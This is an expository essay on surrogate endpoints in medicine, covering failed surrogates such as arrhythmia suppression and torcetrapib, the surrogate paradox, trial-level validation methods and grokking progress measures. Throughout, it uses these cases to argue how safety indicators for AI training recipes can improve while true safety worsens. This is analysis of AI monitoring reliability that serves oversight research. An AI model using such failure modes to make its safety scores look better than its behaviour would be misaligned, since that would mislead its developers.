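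The trial went on with moricizine, which is pharmacologically different and had so far shown a slight trend towards benefit. Deaths during the run-in to the first trial had seemed high, but everyone had taken a drug in that period, so there was no placebo group for comparison. This time the investigators also randomised patients to moricizine or placebo for the first two weeks. In those two weeks 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and three on placebo, and the board ended the trial in July 1991. A trial that counted deaths only after patients had shown a good response would have missed this difference. A developer who discards training runs that go wrong early, and compares recipes only on the rest, could lose the same sort of evidence.

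### Torcetrapib and Oxbryta

HDL cholesterol is called "good cholesterol" because people with more of it tend to have fewer heart attacks. People with more LDL cholesterol tend to have more heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between HDL and LDL particles. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 high-risk patients either a standard statin alone or the statin plus torcetrapib. After a year on torcetrapib, HDL had risen by 72 percent and LDL had fallen by 25 percent. Both changes would suggest fewer heart attacks, but the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25 percent higher with torcetrapib, and the death rate was 58 percent higher (95 percent interval, 14 to 119 percent). The manufacturer stopped all development of the drug in December 2006, NEJM Clinician reported.

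There is at least a plausible mechanism for torcetrapib's harm. The drug also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 millimetres of mercury and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. Neither effect has an obvious connection with HDL. Aldosterone can also lower potassium, and among patients on the drug, those with a larger than typical fall in potassium had a higher risk of death. The investigators looked for this pattern only afterwards, and could not exclude the possibility that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Still, blood pressure is itself a well-established surrogate, and its rise was a reason to worry about the drug even though the two cholesterol measures looked excellent.

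Such failures still happen. Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease, raises levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The FDA approved it in 2019 through accelerated approval, which accepts a surrogate or intermediate endpoint that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Medical Brief reports that in a later study of 236 people, eight patients died on the drug and two on placebo. This is weak evidence on its own. If the groups were of equal size and the drug had no effect, ten deaths would split at least that unevenly about one time in nine. But according to the EMA, the European regulator, another trial also had more deaths than anticipated. The EMA suspended the drug in September 2024 and later recommended that it stay suspended. Pfizer withdrew it from the market.

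### Four diagrams of failure

In 1996 Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew diagrams of how a surrogate can fail, which DeMets's lecture slides at the University of Washington reproduce. In the best case, the disease affects the true outcome (T) only through the surrogate (S), and the intervention acts on the disease before it reaches S. The other four diagrams each show this path broken in a different place.

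The surrogate S may not be on the causal path. If premature beats are only a sign of scarred heart muscle, removing them leaves the scar. Such a surrogate can also change for reasons unrelated to the disease, just as a model's loss changes when a developer splits the text into tokens differently. In monitoring, this usually causes a false alarm.

The disease may also affect T through several paths, while the intervention blocks only the one through S. A drug that lowers cholesterol does nothing about the damage from smoking, so patients may benefit less than the drop in their cholesterol would lead us to expect. Similarly, a developer might filter out one kind of training data and see the indicator drop, while the model still learns much of the skill from the remaining data.

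The intervention may also act on the disease by a path that bypasses S. Maloney notes that beta blockers, for example, improve survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature beats, so a trial that measured only premature beats could have missed a drug that saves lives. Similarly, in Recipe C a capability became more common while the indicator stayed the same.

Finally, the intervention may have effects outside the disease process, and torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure is probably an example. This kind of failure is the hardest to anticipate, because even detailed knowledge of how S relates to the disease doesn't help. Studying HDL, for instance, would not have led anyone to look at aldosterone.

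### Better surrogate, worse outcome

Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the worst of these outcomes the surrogate paradox. In this paradox, the treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the true endpoint, yet the treatment has a negative effect on the true endpoint. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions then in use.

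A small example shows how. Suppose that high values of both S and T are good, that Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and that

S = Z + e₁

T = 2S − 3Z + e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ are independent random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Within either group Z is constant, so a patient with one more point of S has on average two more points of T. The correlation is 0.89, which most researchers would be delighted with. If someone pools the two groups (assuming they are the same size) and ignores treatment, it is still 0.68. Treatment raises S by 1. To find its effect on T, substitute the first equation into the second:

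T = 2(Z + e₁) − 3Z + e₂ = −Z + 2e₁ + e₂.

The treatment raises T by 2 through its effect on S but lowers T by 3 through another route, so T falls by 1 overall.

A trial that measured both S and T would reveal the problem. After adjustment for S, the effect of treatment on T is −3, so the Prentice criterion fails badly, and Freedman and colleagues' "proportion explained" is −2. But people use a surrogate when they are not measuring T. In training, a hundred runs of an old recipe might show that better safety scores go with safer behaviour, but they could not show that a new recipe that improves the score also does damage by another route.

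This is worse for monitoring than an ordinary miss, because an improved indicator looks like positive evidence that the new recipe is safer, while an unchanged one might leave a cautious developer wanting further tests. Something similar has happened in fine-tuning with indicators based on persona directions (directions in a model's activations associated with a type of character).

### Three routes to the paradox

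Tyler VanderWeele showed in 2013 that a positive association between a surrogate S and an outcome T does not guarantee that a treatment's effects on them have the same sign, as *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts. He traced this surrogate paradox to a direct effect of the treatment on the outcome, confounding, or a lack of transitivity.

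In the example above, treatment affects T directly as well as through S. Ruling this route out requires showing that the intervention affects T only through S, or that any other effect it has on T goes in the same direction. A rough limit on the direct effect can also be enough. In the example, treatment would have had no net effect with 2 points of direct damage, so showing that the damage was less than 2 would have shown that treatment helped. Such evidence has to come from earlier comparisons that involved similar interventions and measured both S and T.

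Confounding means that a third factor, U, affects both S and T. Let S = Z + U + noise and T = 3U − S + noise, where U and the noise terms all have variance 1. Treatment raises S by 1, which lowers T by 1, and it has no direct effect on T. But within each group, T is half a point higher for every extra point of S, because patients with a high U tend to have high values of both. In training, U might be a lucky set of starting weights.

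Random assignment of Z does not solve this, because nobody has randomised S. The data also don't show which route is at work. A regression of T on S and Z in this second example gives 0.5S − 1.5Z, which looks just like a direct effect. One remedy is to measure U and adjust for it, if U is known. Another is to change S and see what happens to T. Doctors can rarely do this without changing other things in the patient. AI researchers can alter a model's activations directly, as Park and colleagues did with their image models, and this is one of the few ways training runs can offer better evidence than patients do. But even knowing that S has a positive average causal effect on T does not exclude the paradox, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out.

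One reason is the lack of transitivity. The treatment may raise S in people who gain nothing from the increase and lower it in people who are hurt by the decrease. Suppose S can be 0, 1 or 2, and that 50 percent of patients survive at level 0 and 90 percent at levels 1 and 2. Without treatment, every patient is at level 1, so 90 percent survive. Treatment moves 60 percent of patients up to level 2 and 40 percent down to level 0. The average S rises from 1 to 1.2, but survival falls to 74 percent (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50).

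The mistake here comes from comparing averages. Survival depends only on S, so the Prentice criterion holds exactly. There is no confounding or direct effect, and a higher S never does harm. If treatment had moved half the patients up and half down, average S would not have changed, but survival would have fallen to 70 percent. This kind of failure cannot happen if T never gets worse as S rises and the treatment leaves at least as many patients above every level of S as there would have been without it. Developers with enough runs can check the second condition fairly easily by comparing the whole distribution of an indicator across seeds instead of its mean. With three or four runs per recipe, they would easily miss a change that affects one run in ten.

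Statisticians can seldom rule the paradox out, so they have more recently tried to estimate how likely it is. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) take one study that measured both S and T and a new one that measured only S. They let the relation between S and T differ between the studies by a controlled amount, and calculate the range of effects on T that could result in the new study. In *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, Hsiao and Parast (2026) extend this to several completed studies and estimate the probability of a paradox in the next one. This would suit a developer with a long record of similar recipe changes, but the estimate depends on how far the next change is allowed to depart from the earlier ones.

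### What it costs to wait

Defenders of surrogates reply that insisting on the true endpoint also harms patients. The early mammography trial needed 62,000 women and 18 years. If a drug would cut the yearly death rate from 5 to 4 percent among 100,000 patients, each year of waiting for proof would mean about 1,000 more deaths. These deaths are less visible than those in the arrhythmia trial because nobody can identify the patients the drug would have saved. Even DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, acknowledge that the resources such trials need are a "powerful incentive" to find designs with fewer patients and shorter follow-up. They add that many factors affect how patients feel, function and survive, which tends to dilute the effect of any one treatment. Defenders can also cite validated surrogates, for instance in cancer.

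Accelerated approval gives patients a drug early, and the company then tests whether it helps. The record in cancer is mixed. In 2024, the American Association for Cancer Research reported on a study of 46 such approvals from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit for 43 percent. The FDA had nevertheless converted 63 percent to regular approval, including at least nine without a demonstrated benefit. HealthDay's *Little Benefit Seen for Cancer Drugs Given Accelerated Approval* reports that another 22 percent were withdrawn and 15 percent were still awaiting a decision. The drugs without a demonstrated benefit did not necessarily fail, since some trials had not finished and others may have been too small.

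Whether that is good enough depends on how the possible harm compares with the possible benefit, as it does when deciding whether to investigate an alarm. If the two are equal, the surrogate has to be right more than half the time. The arrhythmia trial's planners hoped to cut sudden deaths by 30 percent, but by the time the board stopped the two drugs, deaths and cardiac arrests from arrhythmia had risen by about 260 percent. With that much harm weighed against that much benefit, the surrogate would have to be right about nine times in ten (260/(30 + 260)). This is a very bad case, seen in hindsight, and most drugs that fail do much less damage.

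The defenders' argument is stronger for a desperate patient with no other treatment than for a developer choosing between two recipes, because the developer can usually keep using the old recipe while testing the new one. It is also stronger when the decision can be reversed, as it was when Pfizer took Oxbryta off the market. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies.

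## Individual-level and trial-level surrogacy in eye disease and cancer

The arrhythmia trial measured both premature beats and deaths, which was enough to show that the surrogate had failed for two drugs. But a single trial, however large, gives only one effect on S and one effect on T, so it could not show how well effects on premature beats predict effects on survival in general. Marc Buyse and Geert Molenberghs encountered this limit while reanalysing a trial in eye disease. They and their colleagues then developed a method that combines many trials, and it is now the best known way to validate a surrogate.

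### One trial gives one point

People with age-related macular degeneration gradually lose their sight. The trial compared the drug interferon-α with placebo in 190 patients at 36 centres. Doctors measured visual acuity as the number of letters a patient could read on a chart with five letters to a line. The true endpoint was acuity after one year, and the candidate surrogate was acuity after six months.

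Interferon turned out to be harmful. By six months, 54 percent of patients on the drug had lost at least two lines of vision, against 37 percent on placebo. By one year, 54 percent on the drug had lost at least three lines, against 38 percent on placebo. The harm was therefore about the same size on the six-month surrogate as on the one-year true endpoint.

Buyse and Molenberghs proposed two quantities to replace Freedman and colleagues' proportion explained. The first is the relative effect,

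RE = β / α,

where α is the treatment's effect on S and β is its effect on T. On the log odds scale, RE in the eye trial was 0.94. The second is the adjusted association, which measures how closely S and T go together among patients on the same treatment. Patients who had lost two lines by six months had 18.5 times the odds of having lost three lines by one year (95 percent interval, 9 to 39).

A researcher could predict β in the next trial by multiplying the new α by the RE of 0.94, but the prediction would be imprecise. The interval for RE ran from 0.20 to 3.15, so the effect on T could be a fifth of the effect on S or three times as large. With ten times as many patients, the interval would have been 0.73 to 1.20. Even then, multiplying by a constant would assume that effects on T are always proportional to effects on S. *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*,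 a set of lecture slides by Molenberghs (2022), calls this a regression through the origin "based on one point". A drug with twice the effect on S might have twice the effect on T, the same effect, or none, and a single trial can't show which. The adjusted association doesn't have this problem, because 190 patients supply 190 pairs of S and T.

### Two correlations in one model

The solution in Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, was to let the treatment effects vary from trial to trial. For patient j in trial i,

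S_ij = μ_Si + α_i Z_ij + ε_Sij

T_ij = μ_Ti + β_i Z_ij + ε_Tij.

Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The two μ terms are the control group's averages in trial i, and α_i and β_i are the treatment effects in that trial. The ε terms are the differences between a patient's values and their own group's averages.

Each level of surrogacy is a squared correlation between a pair of these terms:

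R²_indiv = corr(ε_S, ε_T)²

R²_trial = corr(α_i, β_i)².

(A fuller version of R²_trial also uses the control group's average on S to predict β_i.) If R²_indiv is high, a patient who does better on S than others in the same group of the same trial will usually do better on T as well. If R²_trial is high, trials with larger effects on S usually have larger effects on T. The model doesn't require R²_indiv and R²_trial to be related, so the ε terms could be perfectly correlated while α_i and β_i are unrelated.

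R²_trial also determines how precisely β can be predicted. Suppose researchers measure only S in a new trial and predict β from a straight line fitted to the earlier trials. Even if they knew that line exactly, the true β would vary around the prediction with variance (1 − R²_trial) × Var(β_i). When R²_trial is 0.69, the remaining standard deviation is 56 percent of what it would be without a surrogate.

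The eye data came from one trial, so Buyse and colleagues treated each of its 36 centres as a small trial. They found an R²_trial of 0.69 (95 percent interval, 0.52 to 0.86) and an R²_indiv of 0.48 (0.38 to 0.59). They judged both too low for acuity at six months to stand in for acuity at one year.

The trial-level figure is probably too generous. The centres had 2 to 18 patients each, with an average of about five. Judging by the standard errors for the whole trial, the difference between interferon and placebo in a centre with five patients would have a standard error of about 12 letters, whereas the average effect at six months was about 2 letters. Both of a centre's estimates come from the same few patients, so one patient who does badly worsens both. Even if interferon had the same effect at every centre, the estimates would have an R² of about 0.48 across centres because S and T are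 correlated among patients. Long and colleagues warned of the same bias in cancer screening.

The method gave a much better result in advanced ovarian cancer, where the surrogate for survival was time until the disease progresses. Across 50 units (mostly centres), R²_trial was 0.94 and R²_indiv was 0.89. But using the surrogate would save little time, because most patients died within a year of progression.

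If R²_indiv is high, a doctor can use an early reading to tell a patient what to expect, even if the treatment has no effect. According to *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, researchers can easily test whether R²_indiv is high with data from any series of patients. Researchers can judge a treatment by S only if R²_trial is high, and they need a collection of randomised trials to estimate R²_trial.

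### The surrogate threshold effect in colon cancer

Researchers have not agreed on how high R²_trial must be. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a study of lung cancer, classes anything above 0.5 as good, above 0.75 as very good and above 0.9 as excellent. Buyse and colleagues rejected the eye trial's 0.69, which would be good on that scale.

Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a measure on the scale of the treatment effect. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on S that predicts a non-zero effect on T. To find it, researchers plot each trial's effect on T against its effect on S. They fit a line and draw a band around it that should contain 95 percent of new trials. The threshold is the effect on S at which the edge of the band crosses zero effect on T. For any larger effect on S, the whole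 band lies on the side of benefit.

Colon cancer is one of the best examples. After surgeons remove a tumour, many patients have adjuvant chemotherapy, which is meant to stop the cancer from returning. Finding out whether it prolongs life takes many years, so researchers proposed using disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, tested this surrogate on 10 trials with 10,255 patients. Among individual patients, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.96 (0.95 to 0.97).

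They measured treatment effects as hazard ratios (HR), where 0.8 means that events occur at a 20 percent lower rate on the new treatment. The correlation between the log hazard ratios for the two endpoints was 0.94 across trials, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.01. (No correlation can exceed 1; the interval is an approximation.) The fitted line was

log HR(overall survival) = 0.02 + 0.97 × log HR(disease-free survival),

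so a treatment that cuts the rate of recurrence or death by 20 percent should cut the death rate by about 18 percent. The surrogate threshold effect was a hazard ratio of 0.93, or a reduction of 7 percent.

That threshold assumes the new trial has measured the effect on S without error. In a real trial, the whole confidence interval has to lie below 0.93. A hazard ratio of 0.85 with an interval from 0.76 to 0.95 would be a statistically significant effect on disease-free survival but not enough to predict longer life.

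Sargent, Wieand and colleagues (2005) found similar results in a larger study, *Disease-free survival versus overall survival as a primary end point*, which compared the two endpoints in 18 trials with 20,898 patients. Significance tests on disease-free and overall survival led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons, though they warned that marginal gains in disease-free survival might not carry over to overall survival. *Adjuvant Chemotherapy for Stage II Colon Cancer* reports that disease-free survival at three years remained a valid surrogate for overall survival at five years in eight trials from 1998 to 2009. It attributes this to the course of the disease, in which most recurrences come within the first few years and deaths from the cancer follow soon after.

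The results were more fragile in advanced colorectal cancer, where the surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Across 10 trials with 3,089 patients, the correlation between treatment effects on the two endpoints was 0.99. But one trial with only 150 patients had reported extreme benefits on both. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.74 (0.44 to 1.04), and the threshold hazard ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.77. Buyse and colleagues found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it in the analysis.

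One unusual trial can have this much influence if the other treatments all work about equally well, because their effects then vary too little to show a correlation. The 2008 paper therefore recommends pooling trials of treatments that differ in efficacy. Eight years earlier, Buyse and colleagues had been more hopeful about treatments that do nothing on average, since chance differences between trials could in principle still reveal a perfect surrogate. But two trials of interferon in advanced colorectal cancer found no overall effect on either endpoint and a very poor correlation across sites, and the 2008 paper concludes that validation needs treatments that have some effect. A developer whose recipe changes have almost all been harmless would have the same problem.

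### Good for prognosis, poor for judging treatments

Tumour response, a marked shrinkage of the tumour, is a natural surrogate for survival in advanced cancer. In one set of trials that Buyse and colleagues describe, patients whose tumours responded lived significantly longer, and the new treatments had highly significant effects on response. Yet the treatments' effects on response correlated very poorly with their effects on survival. Doctors could use response to predict which patients would do well, but not which treatments would prolong life. Confounding could explain this, since patients in better general health may be more likely both to respond and to live longer.

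Studies of two other cancers show that a strong correlation among patients guarantees little. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse and colleagues analysed disease-free survival in early HER2-positive breast cancer, using eight trials of drugs that target the HER2 protein. *Evaluating surrogates for overall survival in the adjuvant treatment of bladder cancer* analysed disease-free survival in nine chemotherapy trials with far fewer patients.

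| | Breast cancer | Bladder cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 21,480 | 1,075 |
| Correlation among patients | 0.90 (0.89 to 0.90) | 0.89 (0.87 to 0.90) |
| R² across trials | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) | 0.69 (0.34 to 1.00) |

The correlations among patients are almost identical, but only the breast cancer trials give much assurance about new treatments, and their trial-level figure excludes one outlying trial. Correcting the bladder cancer analysis for estimation error raised R² to 0.89, but the interval ran from 0 to 1, the full range of possible values. In breast cancer, the surrogate could save years, because a fifth of patients have a recurrence or die within about 6 years, while it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

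Some of the correlation among patients also arises because disease-free survival counts deaths as events, and those deaths are part of T. *Biochemical Recurrence Surrogacy for Clinical Outcomes After Radiotherapy* shows how much this can matter in prostate cancer. Biochemical recurrence is a renewed rise in a blood marker after treatment. One version of the surrogate left out deaths from other causes, and its rank correlation with survival was between 0.23 and 0.41 in three groups of trials. A version that counted recurrence or death reached 0.59 to 0.69. Across trials, R² was 0.16 for the first version and 0.56 for the second, and neither met the researchers' preset standard. Similarly, if an indicator shares test questions with the capability score it is meant to predict, the overlap would inflate their correlation.

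### Residual cancer cells in myeloma

Treatment for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, has improved so much that even progression-free survival now takes a long time to measure, so researchers have looked for an earlier indicator. One candidate is minimal residual disease (MRD), the cancer that remains in a patient's blood or bone marrow after treatment. Patients count as MRD-negative if a test finds fewer cancer cells than some threshold, typically one in 100,000 cells.

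On 12 April 2024, an FDA advisory committee considered MRD as an endpoint for myeloma trials. A University of Miami group and an international team, i2TEAMM, each presented a meta-analysis based on the two levels of surrogacy. The FDA now accepts MRD in myeloma as an intermediate endpoint for accelerated approval, a lower status than validated surrogate. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* that no official guideline specifies how strong the statistical evidence must be for either status.

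Under the i2TEAMM researchers' own criteria, a fully validated surrogate needed an R² across trials above 0.8 on at least one of two estimates, with neither estimate below 0.7 and a lower confidence limit above 0.6. It also needed an odds ratio above 3 between S and T among patients. A surrogate counted as reasonably likely to predict benefit if it met a slightly weaker standard across trials or, failing that, if its odds ratio was significantly above 1 and larger than 3. A surrogate could therefore reach the lower status on individual-level evidence alone, although the failure of tumour response shows the risk of relying on such evidence.

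Ge and colleagues applied the method to 11 myeloma trials, with progression-free survival as T and patient data reconstructed from published survival curves. MRD clearly predicted patient outcomes, with MRD-negative patients progressing or dying at a rate about 70 percent lower than the others. The odds ratio was 4.4 (3.8 to 5.0). Across trials, R² was only 0.68, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.89. Under the i2TEAMM rules, MRD would fail on that R² but qualify on its odds ratio. These results may differ from those the committee saw, because Ge and colleagues could use only trials with suitable published curves. R² was also hard to estimate because most of the treatments had similar effects, as in advanced colorectal cancer.

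To test how reliable the rules are, Ge and colleagues simulated sets of 10 to 30 trials with a surrogate whose true strength they knew, and counted how often it passed.

| True R² across trials | Passed as fully validated | Passed as reasonably likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3–6% | 99–100% |
| 0.65 | 23–26% | 97–100% |
| 0.95 | 49–75% | 97–100% |

Almost all surrogates met the lower standard. The method overestimated the odds ratio in every scenario, and when S and T were unrelated among patients (a true odds ratio of 1), the average estimate was 5.6, above the required 3. One explanation Ge and colleagues offer is that patients who live longer have more chance to become responders. Most weak surrogates failed the higher standard, but so did at least a quarter of the excellent ones.

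Some of the simulation results are odd, so the exact percentages may not be reliable. When the true R² was 0.95, the estimates were on average 0.19 too low with 10 trials and 0.26 too low with 30. A sound method should become more accurate with more trials, so part of the problem may lie in the software or in how the researchers generated the data. The simulations also don't show that MRD is a poor surrogate, but if it were, it would probably still have met the lower standard.

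### When the relation depends on the type of drug

Buyse and colleagues call applying a surrogate to a new kind of treatment a "leap of faith", which has to be justified mainly by biology. Advanced colorectal cancer is a good test of whether this is safe, because doctors treat it with several quite different classes of drug. In *A Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic method for modelling surrogate relationships*, Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues (2019) compared three of them: chemotherapy, anti-angiogenic drugs (which stop tumours from growing blood vessels) and anti-EGFR drugs (which block a receptor for growth signals).

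Within each class, they modelled the true effect on T in trial i as

β_i ~ Normal(λ₀ + λ₁α_i, ψ²).

A good surrogate has a slope λ₁ that differs from zero, a variance ψ² close to zero and an intercept λ₀ of zero. The intercept is the expected effect on T when the treatment doesn't change S. It is the most important of the three for a safety monitor, which has to be trustworthy in that case.

The table gives the slopes for progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival, with 95 percent intervals.

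| Class | Trials | Slope from that class alone | Slope when classes share information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 15 | 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55) | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.53) |
| Anti-angiogenic | 11 | 0.48 (0.17 to 0.80) | 0.41 (0.16 to 0.69) |
| Anti-EGFR | 9 | 0.13 (−0.54 to 1.03) | 0.27 (−0.16 to 0.64) |

Papanikos and colleagues conclude that the surrogate works for the first two classes and that the relation is weak for anti-EGFR drugs. But the data don't really establish a difference, because the anti-EGFR interval is wide enough to contain both zero and the slopes of the other two classes.

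This is the usual difficulty with analysing each class separately: there are too few trials in each. Pooling them all would assume that the classes don't differ. A hierarchical model is a compromise, in which each class has its own slope but the slopes come from a common distribution,

λ₁ for class k ~ Normal(m, ξ²).

The model estimates m and ξ from all the classes together. A class with many trials keeps roughly the slope estimated from its own data, while the slope for a class with few trials moves towards the average. In the table, this halves the width of the anti-EGFR interval and doubles that class's estimated slope.

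Papanikos and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data with five classes. In one scenario, a class had a strong surrogate relation but only four trials. Analysing each class separately detected the relation 6 percent of the time, while the hierarchical model detected it 82 percent of the time. The hierarchical model also rarely classified weak relations as strong. When one class was very different from the rest, however, the model pulled that class's slope too far towards the average. A second version handles this better by letting each class either share the common distribution or be estimated separately, with weights that depend on the data. For the real colorectal trials, the weight on sharing was about 0.97 in every class, so the two versions gave nearly the same results.

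The drawback of sharing information across drug classes is that a conclusion about one class can rest on evidence from the others. When Papanikos and colleagues evaluated tumour response as a surrogate for progression-free survival, the anti-EGFR trials were inconclusive by themselves but supported surrogacy once the model shared information across classes. That result will not persuade anyone who doubts that anti-EGFR drugs resemble the others. A completely new class has no trials of its own, so the model can predict its slope only from the distribution common to all classes, and three classes are too few to estimate well how widely slopes vary.

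### Mediation and principal stratification

All these methods measure associations. Randomisation protects the estimates of α_i and β_i from confounding within each trial, but the size of the effect on S is not randomly assigned across trials. Trials with a large effect on S may also have healthier patients or better care after a relapse. Buyse and colleagues suggested in 2000 that a high R²_indiv makes a causal link between S and T likely, which seems too strong when a patient's general health can affect both. Two other schools define surrogacy in causal terms.

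One of them uses mediation analysis, which splits the treatment's effect into a part that passes through S and a part that doesn't. Le Coent, Legrand and Rondeau (2025), in *Tutorial for Surrogate Endpoint Validation Using Joint modeling and Mediation Analysis*, explain how it relates to the multi-trial approach. Write S(1) and S(0) for the values a patient's surrogate would take with and without treatment, and T(z, s) for the outcome under treatment z if the surrogate took the value s. Then

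indirect effect = E[T(1, S(1))] − E[T(1, S(0))]

direct effect = E[T(1, S(0))] − E[T(0, S(0))].

The two add up to the total effect, and the indirect effect divided by the total is the proportion that passes through S.

Freedman and colleagues wanted to estimate the same proportion, but their regression can be badly wrong if something else affects both S and T. In the earlier example of confounding, the treatment lowered T by 1, entirely through S, so the true proportion is 1. The regression adjusted for S gave a treatment effect of −1.5, so the proportion explained would be 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Mediation analysis would give the correct proportion if researchers had measured the confounder. Otherwise they have to assume that there isn't one, which they cannot check in an ordinary trial. Most mediation analyses also use a single trial, so their results may not apply to other treatments. Le Coent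 and colleagues combine the two approaches in one model, which estimates the proportion along with both levels of association.

Some statisticians object to T(1, S(0)), the outcome of a patient who takes the drug but whose tumour behaves as if they had not, because for many surrogates it is hard to say what that would mean. Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed in 2002, avoids this quantity and groups patients by the pair S(0) and S(1). With tumour response as the surrogate, the four groups are patients who would respond with or without the new drug, in neither case, only with the drug, and only without it. In this approach, S is a good surrogate if the drug affects T among patients whose response it changes and has no effect on T among the rest.

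Treatment cannot move patients from one such group to another, so comparing treated and untreated patients within a group is fair. Responders on the drug are not comparable to responders on the control treatment, because some patients who responded on the drug would not have responded without it.

Nobody can see which group a patient belongs to, because each patient either gets the drug or does not. Suppose 60 percent of patients respond on the drug and 40 percent on the control treatment. The share who respond only because of the drug could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent. If the drug never prevents a response, the share is exactly 20 percent, but nobody can tell which responders they are. Molenberghs describes a related measure, the correlation between the treatment's effect on a patient's S and its effect on the same patient's T. This measure depends on the correlation between a patient's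 results with and without treatment. No ordinary trial can estimate that correlation, so researchers calculate the measure under a range of assumptions.

A developer can sometimes observe both by training with the same seed under the old recipe and again under the new one. If the change is small and comes late in training, the two runs share most of their history, and the difference between them is close to an individual effect. If the new recipe changes the architecture or all of the data, the runs may have little in common besides the seed.

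## Grokking and the indicators that rise before test accuracy

Estimating trial-level surrogacy takes many interventions, with both S and T measured for each. Training large models that many times is too expensive, but a small network can be trained on arithmetic in a few minutes. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found that such a network can fit its training examples, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve abruptly to near-perfect accuracy, which they called grokking. This makes these networks a good test of indicators, because during the plateau neither training accuracy nor test accuracy (accuracy on examples left out of training) shows that a change is coming.

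### A network that adds on a circle

Most studies of grokking use modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 = 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The model soon answered every training pair correctly, but learned to answer the others only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

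They then worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The middle layers combine the two inputs with a standard trigonometric identity,

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

and the matching one for the sine. The last layer gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With a single value of k, the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose peaks coincide only at the right answer. When the researchers deleted everything else from the network's output, its loss fell by 70 percent.

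Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually as a mechanism forms. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circular algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network starts to rely on the algorithm for answers it had memorised.

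| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The algorithm forms during the middle period, while training and test loss are both flat. In the last period, weight decay (a setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step) removes the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps. So for thousands of epochs, ordinary testing did not reveal the network's partly formed ability to add. The researchers could reveal it by deleting the rest of the output, much as Park and colleagues revealed a hidden ability in their image models.

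Neither measure could have served as a monitor, because the five frequencies come from the finished network and nobody would have known them at epoch 5,000. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict when the jump will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. The evidence, that S and T move in a certain order within a run, is also the weakest of the three kinds. It doesn't show whether a recipe that makes restricted loss fall sooner also makes the network generalise sooner.

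Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, had already found gradual progress behind a sudden jump in a different task. The network receives a string of random bits and must predict whether the number of ones in a few secret positions is odd or even. A guess that gets even one position wrong does no better than chance, so the error rate doesn't show how close the network is to finding the right positions. In a million trials, no network succeeded early, as a few would have if they were searching at random. Barak and colleagues also proved that, in an idealised network, training steadily strengthens the weights on the right positions while the error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all of training.

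In these experiments, how long a network took depended heavily on its starting weights and much less on which examples it saw. Starting weights are therefore likely to confound any comparison across seeds.

### Weight norm as a rival indicator

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Anyone can compute it at any checkpoint without knowing what the network is learning. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, made it a leading explanation of grokking. Plotted against the weight norm, training loss typically looks like an L and test loss like a U. A network with a large norm can therefore fit its training data without generalising, and generalises only after weight decay brings the norm down. Using this idea, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

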